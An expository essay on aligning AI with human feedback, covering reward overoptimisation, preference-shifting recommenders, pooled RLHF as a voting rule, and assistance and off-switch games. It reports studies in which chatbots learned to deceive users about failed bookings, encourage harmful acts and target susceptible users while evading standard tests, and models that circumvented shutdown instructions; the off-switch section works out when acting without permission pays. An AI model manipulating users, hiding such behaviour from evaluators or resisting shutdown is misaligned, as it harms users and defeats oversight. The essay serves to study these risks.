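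There is less evidence from real users. In Meta's experiment, the chatbot trained most heavily to earn hearts received more of them than the version without that training, but it had the lowest helpfulness score. Anyone looking only at hearts would have missed the loss in helpfulness.

Combining several reward models can reduce overoptimisation, according to research that Aouad and colleagues cite. If a reply counts as good only when all the models score it highly, a system gains little from exploiting an error that only one model makes. It can still exploit errors that the models share, which are likely if the models learned from the same raters.

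A developer can also increase the optimisation pressure in stages, ask new raters to compare each version with the last, and stop when the raters no longer see an improvement. This should work for a chatbot that says goodbye too often, because raters would soon notice and the developer could restore the previous version. It would be much less useful for an agent that runs an electricity grid, where the first visible sign of too much optimisation might be a blackout.

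## Objectives that change the people they are learned from

Asking raters to compare each new version of a system with the last is a good safeguard only if the system has not changed the raters' standards. A video feed can get more clicks by finding videos its users like, or by gradually shifting their tastes towards whatever is easiest to supply. A developer who measures success in clicks will count both as improvements. Training can produce this influence without anyone intending it, because it strengthens whatever behaviour led to high scores.

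Suppose an evening of scrolling changes a user's values as follows.

| | An evening of reading | An evening of scrolling |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 10 | 4 |
| Values after the influence | 3 | 12 |

If we score each evening by what the user feels at the time, the influence looks good, because the changed user gets 12 from scrolling and the original user got only 10 from reading. By the user's original values, the influence replaces an evening worth 10 with one worth 4. The true objective, r*, changes with the user, so a system could match it perfectly at every moment and still do something the user would originally have rejected.

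### A model in which the reward can change

The standard mathematical model of an AI system's decisions, a Markov decision process, has a single reward function that never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates outcomes, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Their model differs from the standard one in two ways:

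- The probability of what happens next is T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). The system's action, a, can therefore change the person's cognitive state from θ to θ′ as well as changing the world from s to s′.
- Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, which can score any event, including events that happen when the person is in a different state. The original reader, for instance, can have a view about evenings spent scrolling after the influence.

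Sometimes one policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, and the developer can choose that policy. Otherwise, the developer has to decide which reward functions count. Better data would not remove this choice, because it arises even when the developer already knows every reward function and how each action would change the person, as Carroll and colleagues assume.

### When influence pays

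In the example, the user still has their original values on the first evening of scrolling, so that evening is worth only 4. Later evenings are worth 12 each. Over n evenings, the totals as felt at the time are:

reading = 10n

scrolling = 4 + 12(n − 1) = 12n − 8

The totals are equal after four evenings, and scrolling is ahead from the fifth. A system that plans three evenings ahead would therefore not influence the user, but one that plans a year ahead would. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after changing to the second. If the best long-run average reward after the influence is higher than the best available without it, maximising reward as felt over a long enough period will favour the influence.

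Making systems short-sighted would not prevent all harmful influence, because some of it is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click today but makes users trust the feed less tomorrow, so only a system that optimises over a longer period has an incentive to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer planning periods. A very short-sighted system also couldn't learn to teach someone a subject that takes several lessons.

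The calculation depends on comparing 12 after the influence with 10 before it. The user's choices cannot justify that comparison, because they reflect only differences in reward between the options available at the time. Adding 100 to both of the user's original values would leave the predicted choices unchanged but make the influence look like a large loss. If the numbers measured pleasure on a common scale, a hedonist could reasonably say that the influenced user is better off. A developer who adds up clicks or ratings over time assumes such a scale without having measured it.

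### Whose values should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a developer could give a system. The table shows them applied to ten evenings with the user in the example, who would keep reading if the system did nothing.

| Objective | Values used to score each evening | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's values that evening | Scrolling | Favours making people easier to satisfy |
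| Final reward | The user's values at the end | Scrolling | Ignores what the user wanted before |
| Initial reward | The user's values at the start | Reading | Can lock in values the user would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | The values the user would have had without the system | Reading | Gives up on helping people change for the better |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's values that evening, with a ban on altering how they develop | Reading | May forbid almost everything |
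| Myopic reward | The user's values that evening, with no planning ahead | Reading | Allows influence that pays at once, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the developer considers correct | Depends on the choice | The developer has to justify the choice |
| ParetoUD | All the values the user could come to have | Reading | Often allows only inaction |

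Current methods roughly correspond to some of these objectives. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble real-time reward. RLHF resembles final reward, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them. Fitting a reward model once and then using it to train a chatbot for long conversations is closer to initial reward.

Initial reward gives the right answer in the example only because the developer learned the user's values before the user was influenced. If the developer had learned them afterwards, the system would keep the user scrolling and try to reverse any renewed interest in reading. Collecting new data might not help, since the influenced user would ask for more scrolling.

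Even a system that optimises the user's original values can have reason to influence the user. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life. A system that maximises his initial values would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

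ParetoUD is the most cautious proposal that still permits some influence. It requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have, and then rules out any policy that another acceptable policy improves on. The scrolling feed fails because the original user loses 6 points for each evening of scrolling. A system that found better books, worth 11 points to the original user and 5 to the influenced one, would pass.

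This is a demanding version of the comparative claim that people do better with a system than without it. But it gives a veto to every self the system could create, including selves it should never create. If some possible version of the user hated good books, the system could not recommend them. *Constructive Alignment* similarly argues that the rule would probably recommend inaction in many real situations.

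### Chatbots trained on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which chatbots learned to manipulate simulated users when manipulation earned good ratings. The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and collected new conversations.

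They used four settings:

- *Therapy*: users describe a harmful temptation, such as gambling, and give high ratings to replies that encourage it.
- *Booking*: the chatbot tries to book a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error.
- *Advice*: users are unsure whether to try something harmful. Those who try it have a good experience and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
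- *Politics*: users ask questions that reveal their political opinions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, a pharmacist with a gambling habit said she was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The chatbot called the plan clever and told her she was only borrowing against her future winnings. In the booking setting, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded or tried to put users off their trip. In the advice setting, it left out the risks and greatly increased the share of users who went ahead.

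The advice setting comes closest to changing people to get a higher score, since the chatbot turned undecided users into users who acted and then gave better ratings. In the therapy and politics settings, the chatbot mostly exploited wishes and opinions that users already had, and in the booking setting it deceived them. A preference must be informed to be good evidence of benefit, so deception undermines that evidence, but it needn't change anyone's values.

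The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Even when just 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them while behaving properly with everyone else. At that rate, someone who checked 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to reveal the problem, because the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original.

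In these tests, the chatbot could read a profile that hinted at whether the user was gullible. Williams and colleagues therefore replaced the hint with the user's favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target susceptible users even faster. In another version, half the users were susceptible but all began with the same kinds of message, so the chatbot had to infer who was susceptible from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users. A chatbot that guesses whom to target can therefore also harm people whose own feedback would have discouraged the harmful behaviour.

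Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations often helped. In the booking setting, though, it stopped the chatbot from lying but led it to talk users out of booking, which is harder to notice.

These results are strong evidence that feedback can teach a chatbot to manipulate, but weak evidence about how often this happens. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, and some of their assumptions were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always failed. Conversations lasted one or two turns, and when the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm. The experiments therefore don't show whether a chatbot would learn to reshape someone's values over months.

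### Evidence from real people

The evidence from real people is less direct. Williams and colleagues cite a user study by Wen and colleagues (2024), which found that RLHF can teach a model to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions. This supports the results on deception, but it doesn't show that the model changed what people want, since a person who wrongly believes that some code works still wants code that works.

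*Constructive Alignment* describes an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what people saw in their feeds changed the emotions they expressed in their own posts. This shows that a feed can influence people on a large scale, though a change in expressed emotion is not necessarily a change in values. People valued Facebook less after the 2018 deactivation trial, which suggests that using a platform can also affect how much people want it, though nobody has shown that a ranking algorithm learned to produce this effect.

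### Which changes are acceptable

Almost any system that people use for long will affect what they want, so a ban on all influence would be impractical. Developers need a way to separate acceptable changes in what people want from unacceptable ones.

An AI system could be allowed to change a person's preferences only if the person endorses the change beforehand. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tries to order some. If her earlier wishes have authority, the assistant should refuse. This standard also rules out a scrolling feed that changes users in ways they would have rejected beforehand. But it gives a person's earlier self a lot of power over the later one, and people are often poor judges of things they have never tried. Someone with no interest in opera, for example, cannot easily say whether they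 would be glad to come to enjoy it.

Another possibility is to ask afterwards. *Constructive Alignment* includes a constraint of this kind:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's final set of preferences, and D measures how much the person, judging by those preferences, would rather have taken some readily available alternative. The constraint keeps this dissatisfaction below a limit, ε, so it would rule out a feed that users come to regret. However, the more completely a system manipulates someone, the easier the constraint is to satisfy. The scrolling feed satisfies it because the influenced user values scrolling at 12 and reading at 3, and so has no regrets.

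*Constructive Alignment* therefore adds further constraints. One limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values, as when someone works longer hours to support a family and the hours damage family life. The paper also requires that preference changes rest on accurate beliefs, stay within limits that guard against manipulation, and leave people more able to direct their own lives. These additions are sensible, but the limit on conflict has a loophole. If a user wants to scroll but values reading, a feed can end the conflict by destroying the user's interest in reading.

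That loophole is a reason to examine how a preference formed. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses adaptive preferences, which people unconsciously adjust to fit what they can get. The title refers to the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster questions why we should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if a lack of options has shaped those wants. A person can become more satisfied by getting more or by wanting less, and a satisfaction score may not show which has happened. Ruan lists narrowing people's wants as one way an AI system can become better at satisfying them.

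Carroll and colleagues give a hypothetical example based on the cooking game Overcooked. A player enjoys delivering soup on plates, doesn't care about putting onions in pots, and gradually comes to enjoy whichever task they do. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes handling onions has more opportunities for enjoyment. A robot that maximised the enjoyment the player felt at the time could block the plates until the player gave up and started carrying onions. A robot that maximised the player's initial values might instead stop the player from ever handling onions, in case they came to enjoy it. Both robots would control the player's preferences by restricting their actions.

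Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from those that people deliberately cultivate and those that they learn from experience. Adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the missing option returns. Participants in the Facebook trial might have valued Facebook less after time away simply because they couldn't use it, but they continued to use it less after they regained access. That makes it more likely that they had learned something about life without it.

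Not every adaptive preference is suspect. Someone who loses the use of their legs and comes to love wheelchair basketball has adjusted to having fewer options, but it would be insulting to dismiss their new passion for that reason. The philosopher Donald Bruckner (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that the person's own endorsement can help to identify the rational ones. Relying on endorsement is reasonable when an accident removed the options, but less reassuring when a system did, because the same system may have produced the endorsement.

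Another safeguard is to make sure that people can change their minds. A user who can reset a feed, find alternatives and leave easily has a chance to correct a change that went badly. But a heavy scroller may never think of resetting the feed. Some excellent changes, such as learning to read, are also hard to undo.

### Education and friendship

Teachers and friends change what people want, often without asking, and most of us are grateful for it. If such influence is good, it may seem unfair to object when a machine does the same. *Constructive Alignment* points out that schools try to teach children fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Carroll and colleagues agree that influence can be the main benefit of a tutoring or therapy system.

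Two cases show why a formula can't easily separate good influence from bad. In the first, a recommender system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Before the change, he scores conspiracy content at −100 and being left alone at 10. Afterwards, he scores the content at 100 and its absence at −100. In the second, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired, to exercise. She gives the nudge and its absence the same scores as Bob gives the content and its absence, −100 and 10 while she is tired, then 100 and −100 once she is energised.

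The two cases are mathematically identical, so any rule that uses only these numbers must treat them alike. Most people would object to what happens to Bob and be more sympathetic to the trainer, although some would say the trainer should leave Diana alone. The reasons for treating the cases differently lie outside the numbers. Bob's new preferences depend on false beliefs, whereas Diana correctly believes that exercise will make her feel better and may have hired the trainer for this purpose.

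Good teachers also have different goals from a click-maximising feed. A piano teacher wants the pupil to play well, and can check this without asking how much the pupil enjoyed the lesson. If teachers' pay depended entirely on pupils' ratings, they would have a reason to set easy pieces and encourage pupils to be content with them. So although education can improve people's preferences, a system optimised for their reactions may not, because its objective doesn't favour making people wiser over making them easier to please.

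Teaching a child who hates practising might fail the test of endorsement beforehand but pass the others, because the teacher is open about the aim, the child can eventually give up, and many adults are glad they learned. If the scrolling feed works covertly and hides the alternatives, it passes only the test of endorsement afterwards. Endorsement afterwards is much better evidence of benefit when the person knows how their preferences changed and is free to reverse the change.

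A developer can partly test whether a system changes people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with how a person's preferences would have developed without the system, which a developer can estimate using a randomly chosen control group. If people given a new feed lose interest in reading and the control group doesn't, the developer can tell the people with the new feed what happened, give them the old one for a few weeks and then let them choose. If they understand the change, have recently tried both feeds and still prefer the new one, their choice is a much better reason to supply it than more clicks would be.

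## One learned objective for many people

A user who understands how a feed has changed her can decide for herself whether to keep it. But when many people share one chatbot, a change that helps some of them can hurt others. Standard RLHF settles such conflicts by pooling everyone's comparisons and fitting a single reward model to them.

Suppose a chatbot can give answer A or answer B to a question. Compared with B, answer A makes 60% of people better off by 1 unit of welfare and 40% worse off by 3. Switching from B to A changes average welfare by:

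0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, A wins 60% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model converts this into a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in A's favour, so training makes the chatbot more likely to give A. Every rater has judged their own interests correctly, and more comparisons would only confirm the 60%.

A comparison records which answer someone prefers, but not how strongly. Mistakes give some information about strength, because people err more often when less is at stake. If everyone in the example chose with β = 1, people who gain 1 from A would pick it 73% of the time, and people who lose 3 would pick it only 5% of the time. A would win about 46% of comparisons, so the reward model would correctly score B higher. But once β rises above about 1.6, A wins most comparisons, so more careful raters can make the pooled result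 worse.

### A hidden voting rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's comparisons but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that when there is hidden context, a reward model trained in the standard way ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the other options. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give each option any score.

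Suppose 51% of people prefer answer A to answer B, so A wins when these are the only options. The developer then adds C, a clumsier rewording of B that everyone likes slightly less than B.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% |

B now has the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable answers over those with a narrow majority. This can be a sensible compromise, but here B won only because the developer added a near-copy of it. Language models easily produce many versions of one answer, so the result can depend on how many versions of each answer the model happened to produce. Giving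 less weight to answers with many near-copies reduces the problem, but someone has to decide what counts as a near-copy.

Real reward models can also fail in a way that the Borda rule does not, because they score all answers with the same parameters, so improving the fit to one comparison can worsen the fit to another. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that such a model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

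Pooling works under some conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking orders options by average utility if individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for every option. This assumption may be roughly true when people judge how clearly a chatbot explains something, but it is false when a minority has much more at stake in one answer than in the others.

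The paper's example is a chatbot that advises American high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled comparisons of responses teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This slightly improves the advice for most users but could leave poorer students unaware of how to pay for college.

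### How much average welfare pooling can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the possible loss. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model with the same β. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means people may get only half the average utility they could have had.

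Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person provides one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

If people choose their least preferred option over their favourite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and D is about 2.3. No method can then guarantee more than about 43% of the best average utility.

The proof uses a population whose pooled comparisons don't distinguish between the answers. With β = 4.6, suppose 19% of people get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from every other answer, while the other 81% get 0 from A and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority nearly always picks A and the majority picks it about 39% of the time, so A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. Every other pair is also evenly matched. A's average utility is 0.19 and each other answer's is about 0.08, but a developer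 who sees only the pooled results can't tell which answer is A.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee, D. It looks for a mix of answers that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other mix. For example, if majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it divides its replies among all three. The guarantee for standard RLHF is worse than D but no worse than D², which is about 5.5 when β = 4.6.

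These figures for RLHF apply when the trained policy can move any distance from its starting point. When KL divergence is limited, Gölz and colleagues find that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, while the guarantee for Nash learning stays the same. In their example, most comparisons involve an answer that the starting policy almost never gives. Fitting those comparisons makes the reward model less accurate on the two answers the chatbot will choose between.

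Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that this mismatch, not RLHF itself, causes the exponential loss. If raters compare answers drawn from the starting policy, a version of RLHF with capped rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. This gives developers a good reason to collect comparisons of answers their own system tends to produce. Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

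These bounds all describe worst cases, so they are mainly evidence against a guarantee of benefit. But the example at the start of this section is also a counterexample to the comparative claim. If a chatbot gave answer B before training, training would leave people worse off on average. Nash learning would not prevent this, because it would also choose the majority's answer.

### Reasons to misreport

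People who share a learned objective have a reason to influence it. In the example with the reworded answer, A's supporters can see that B is about to win. If they all claim to prefer C, the clumsy rewording, to B, the Borda counts become 51% for A, 50% for C and 49% for B, so A wins.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) studies a robot that learns from several people's demonstrations and then acts for all of them. In an assistance game with one person, the person and the robot share an objective, but with several people, each may also want to outweigh the others. In a simulation with two people, the robot pooled their demonstrations using inverse reinforcement learning. The second person did best by demonstrating what she wanted when their interests were similar, but when their interests conflicted, she did better by demonstrating something else to offset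 the first person's influence.

Fickinger and colleagues use a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show that this problem is hard to avoid. Suppose people care much less about a demonstration than about what the robot does later, and the robot's method involves no chance. Then everyone can have a best strategy that doesn't depend on what others do only if the method lets one person decide or limits the robot to two possible behaviours.

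People have less reason to lie when they bear the consequences of what they demonstrate. If misleading the robot would bring someone 2 extra units of welfare later, but each false demonstration loses them 0.5, lying leaves them worse off once it takes more than four demonstrations. People lose almost nothing by misrating a chatbot's reply, so RLHF mostly lacks this deterrent.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) examine a method designed for raters with different preferences. They show that one rater can make its result almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. A method that never rewards lying would remove the incentive to do this, but without further assumptions it can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best average welfare with k raters, or 2.5% with 40 raters.

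Kleine Buening and colleagues propose using the median of people's estimated preferences. If five people give a feature weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the person who gave 5 can raise the average from 3 to 22 by claiming a weight of 100, but the median stays at 3. Under extra assumptions, using the median leaves little incentive to lie and approaches the best result as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

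These results show what could happen but don't measure how often raters lie. Paid contractors usually have little to gain from changing a chatbot they may never use. The risk is greater when a developer learns from ratings from the public on a contested subject, because an organised group could supply many of the ratings.

### People who are never asked

If the raters included none of the 40% who lose from answer A, A would win every comparison and the data would not show their loss. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* similarly notes that a model trained on labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors does not optimise society's preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that their raters represent the population, so their results do not address this problem.

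Even a perfect sample of users leaves out people who are affected by a system but do not use it. A landlord might give a high rating to a threatening letter that a chatbot wrote, but the tenant who receives it can't rate it. A developer could recruit tenants as raters or estimate the letter's effects on them. Either way, the developer must first decide that tenants count and how much weight to give them.

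### Detecting disagreement

A developer can at least find out where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. When they trained the model on only one kind of comparison, the reply explained 89% or 77% of the variation in predicted scores, depending on the kind. When they trained it on both, the reply explained only 53%, which correctly indicated that the model lacked relevant information, in this case which criterion each rater had used.

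They then tried judging each reply by a pessimistic score near the bottom of its predicted range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, but the best pessimistic model did so 13% of the time. Its accuracy at recognising helpful replies was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

This is a useful safeguard, but the disagreement came from two sets of instructions, not from people with different interests. Pessimism also involves a value judgement. It gives extra weight to whoever likes a reply least, so a developer has to decide whether that person deserves protection or is just hard to please.

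Halpern and colleagues note that if each person makes only one comparison, a population that doesn't care which of two answers it gets looks the same as one split evenly between people who strongly prefer one answer and people who strongly prefer the other. If the developer asked everyone twice, indifferent people would often contradict themselves, while committed people rarely would. Under some assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole mix of preferences, but the training method must keep track of who gave which answers. Standard RLHF and Nash learning do not, and Gölz and colleagues show that these methods' worst-case guarantees do not fall below D when people answer more questions.

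### Separate objectives for different people

Some conflicts disappear when people can be given different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives the example of two equally common types of user who prefer opposite responses, with each user getting a utility of 1 from the preferred response and 0 from the other. Any fixed mix of the two responses gives an average utility of 0.5, but a system that recognises each user's type can achieve 1.

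One method learns a single policy that takes account of the groups a user belongs to, even when the groups overlap. Researchers tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served group, the best fixed mix of coffees would have scored 28% higher than the mix chosen by Nash learning, but only 8% higher than the new method's choices.

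Personalisation works only if the developer knows something about users that predicts what they want. The developer must also decide which groups to recognise, and a minority that isn't listed gets no guarantee of its own. Many decisions can't be personalised. A hospital can't give the same kidney to two patients, and a chatbot personalised for a landlord still affects the tenant.

### Choosing a rule openly

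When people must share an outcome, a developer can state the rule the system will use to resolve their disagreements. The choice of rule matters even in the opening example.

| Rule | Answer given | Change in average welfare compared with always giving B | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | A | −0.6 | Everyone's preference counts equally, however much is at stake |
| Maximise average welfare | B | 0 | Large gains to some people can justify losses to others |
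| Minimise the largest individual loss | B | 0 | A severe loss matters more than many small gains |
| Follow a randomly chosen person | A 60% of the time | −0.36 | Everyone deserves an equal chance to decide |
| Give each person their preferred answer | A to 60%, B to 40% | +0.6 | People may have what suits them if it affects nobody else |

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how a developer can combine such aims, for instance by maximising average welfare while limiting how much any person or group may lose. Suppose only 10% of people lost 3 from answer A and the other 90% gained 1. Average welfare would rise by 0.6, but a rule that nobody may lose more than 2 would still exclude A.

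One defence of adding up individual utilities is a theorem of Harsanyi's. If society's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, those preferences must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, and not everyone accepts that only the sum matters. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies utilities ranks the equal outcome higher, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

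Rules that discourage lying can conflict with rules that protect people who have a lot to lose. Following a randomly chosen person's preferences gives nobody a reason to lie. Another method that Wojtowicz and colleagues describe uses only the direction of each person's preference on each question, which removes the incentive to exaggerate. But ignoring the strength of preferences led to the wrong answer in the opening example.

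### Comparing one person's gain with another's loss

To maximise average welfare or minimise the largest loss, a developer has to compare how much different people have at stake. The developer cannot make this comparison from choices alone, because a larger reward difference and a higher β affect choices in the same way. A model that assumes the same β for everyone will treat people who choose more carefully as though they had more at stake.

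Researchers often settle the matter by convention. In one of their models, Fickinger and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities add up to the same total. A convention like this can change which answer is best. If we rescale the opening example so that each person has 1 unit at stake, switching to A raises average welfare by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so A becomes the better answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that letting a few people with extreme preferences dominate everyone else could be dangerous. Equal scales prevent this, but under them missing out on college counts as no worse than reading an irrelevant paragraph. To justify unequal scales, a developer needs evidence from outside the comparisons, such as whether students enrol or how much distress people report. Which evidence counts depends on the theory of welfare. A hedonist would compare suffering, and someone who believes in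 objective goods would compare opportunities such as education. A desire theorist would need a common scale for the strength of people's desires, which is harder to find.

Someone who rejects all such comparisons can still support changes that make nobody worse off. But with millions of users, few changes meet that standard. In the opening example, neither switching to A nor switching to B would.

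A rough comparison of gains and losses is often enough. If a proportion p of people prefer A and choose reliably, A lowers average welfare only when the minority's average loss is more than p/(1 − p) times the majority's average gain. With 60% in favour, the threshold is 1.5, and with 90% it is 9. If 80% of the admissions chatbot's users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, leaving it out lowers average welfare when poorer students lose more than four times as much as the others gain. A developer can be confident that the ratio is above four without knowing whether it is 50 or 500.

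## Assistants that stay uncertain about the objective

When a developer fits an objective once and a system then maximises it, any mistake in r̂ remains until someone notices it and retrains the system. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, proposes that machines should instead begin without knowing the objective and keep learning about it as they work. He gives three principles for building them:

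1. The machine's only objective is to realise people's preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell wants machines to be "provably beneficial to humans". His proposal is the leading attempt to turn the expectation of benefit into a theorem.

### The assistance game

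The mathematical version of the proposal is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A person and a machine act in the same environment. Let θ stand for what the person wants, s for the state of the world, and a_H and a_R for the actions of the person and the machine. At each step both receive the same reward:

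R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

The person knows θ. The machine starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible θ, and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. A solution to the game is a pair of policies, one for the person and one for the machine, with the highest expected total reward.

Uncertainty makes no difference to a machine that can never learn more about what the person wants, because it can maximise the average of the possible objectives. But if the person will later reveal more about what they want, the machine may do better to wait or ask than to maximise the current average.

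The person also has a reason to choose actions that reveal what she wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that it is not always best for the pair if the person behaves as though the machine weren't there, as standard IRL assumes she does. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates this with a person and a robot cooking together. If the person wanted soup, she would pick up tomatoes, so when she picks up something else, the robot can infer that she wants the other dish.

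RLHF rewards a machine for a rater's approval, whereas an assistance game rewards it according to the person's actual objective, θ. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that this removes incentives for deception. If the user wanted working software, for instance, the machine would gain nothing by hiding a failed installation. However, the machine can't observe θ and has to estimate it from what people do, so it still needs a model of human behaviour. An assistance game improves on RLHF because the machine can treat approval as evidence about the objective instead of as the objective itself.

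### The off-switch calculation

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it usually can't achieve the goal once it is off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an experiment in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes circumvented a shutdown instruction so they could finish their tasks.

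In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a machine that is uncertain about its objective would leave its off switch enabled. The machine is considering an action that may be good or bad for a person. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4.

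| What the machine does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Acts without asking | 2.8 |
| Defers to a person who always judges correctly | 6 |
| Defers to a person who errs 20% of the time | 4.16 |

Acting immediately brings 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. A person who always judges correctly allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring brings 0.6 × 10 = 6. The extra 3.2 comes entirely from the losses that the person prevents. If the person errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, the value of deferring is:

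6(1 − e) − 3.2e = 6 − 9.2e

This equals 2.8 when e is about 0.35. If the person errs more often than that, the machine serves the person's own objective better by acting without permission.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a person who never errs is never worse than the machine's best alternative. It is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad, though the advantage shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average, and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 40.5. The gain is so small that deferring stops being worthwhile if Alice gives the wrong answer more than about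 1.2% of the time.

A machine that succeeds in learning the objective will therefore tend to have less reason to defer to people. This is sometimes desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

If the machine's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is:

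σ²S − |μ|C

Here C is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess, and S is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving rises with the action's value. If the person never errs and the action's mean value is 1, the advantage is about 0.08 when σ = 1 and 0.40 when σ = 2. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

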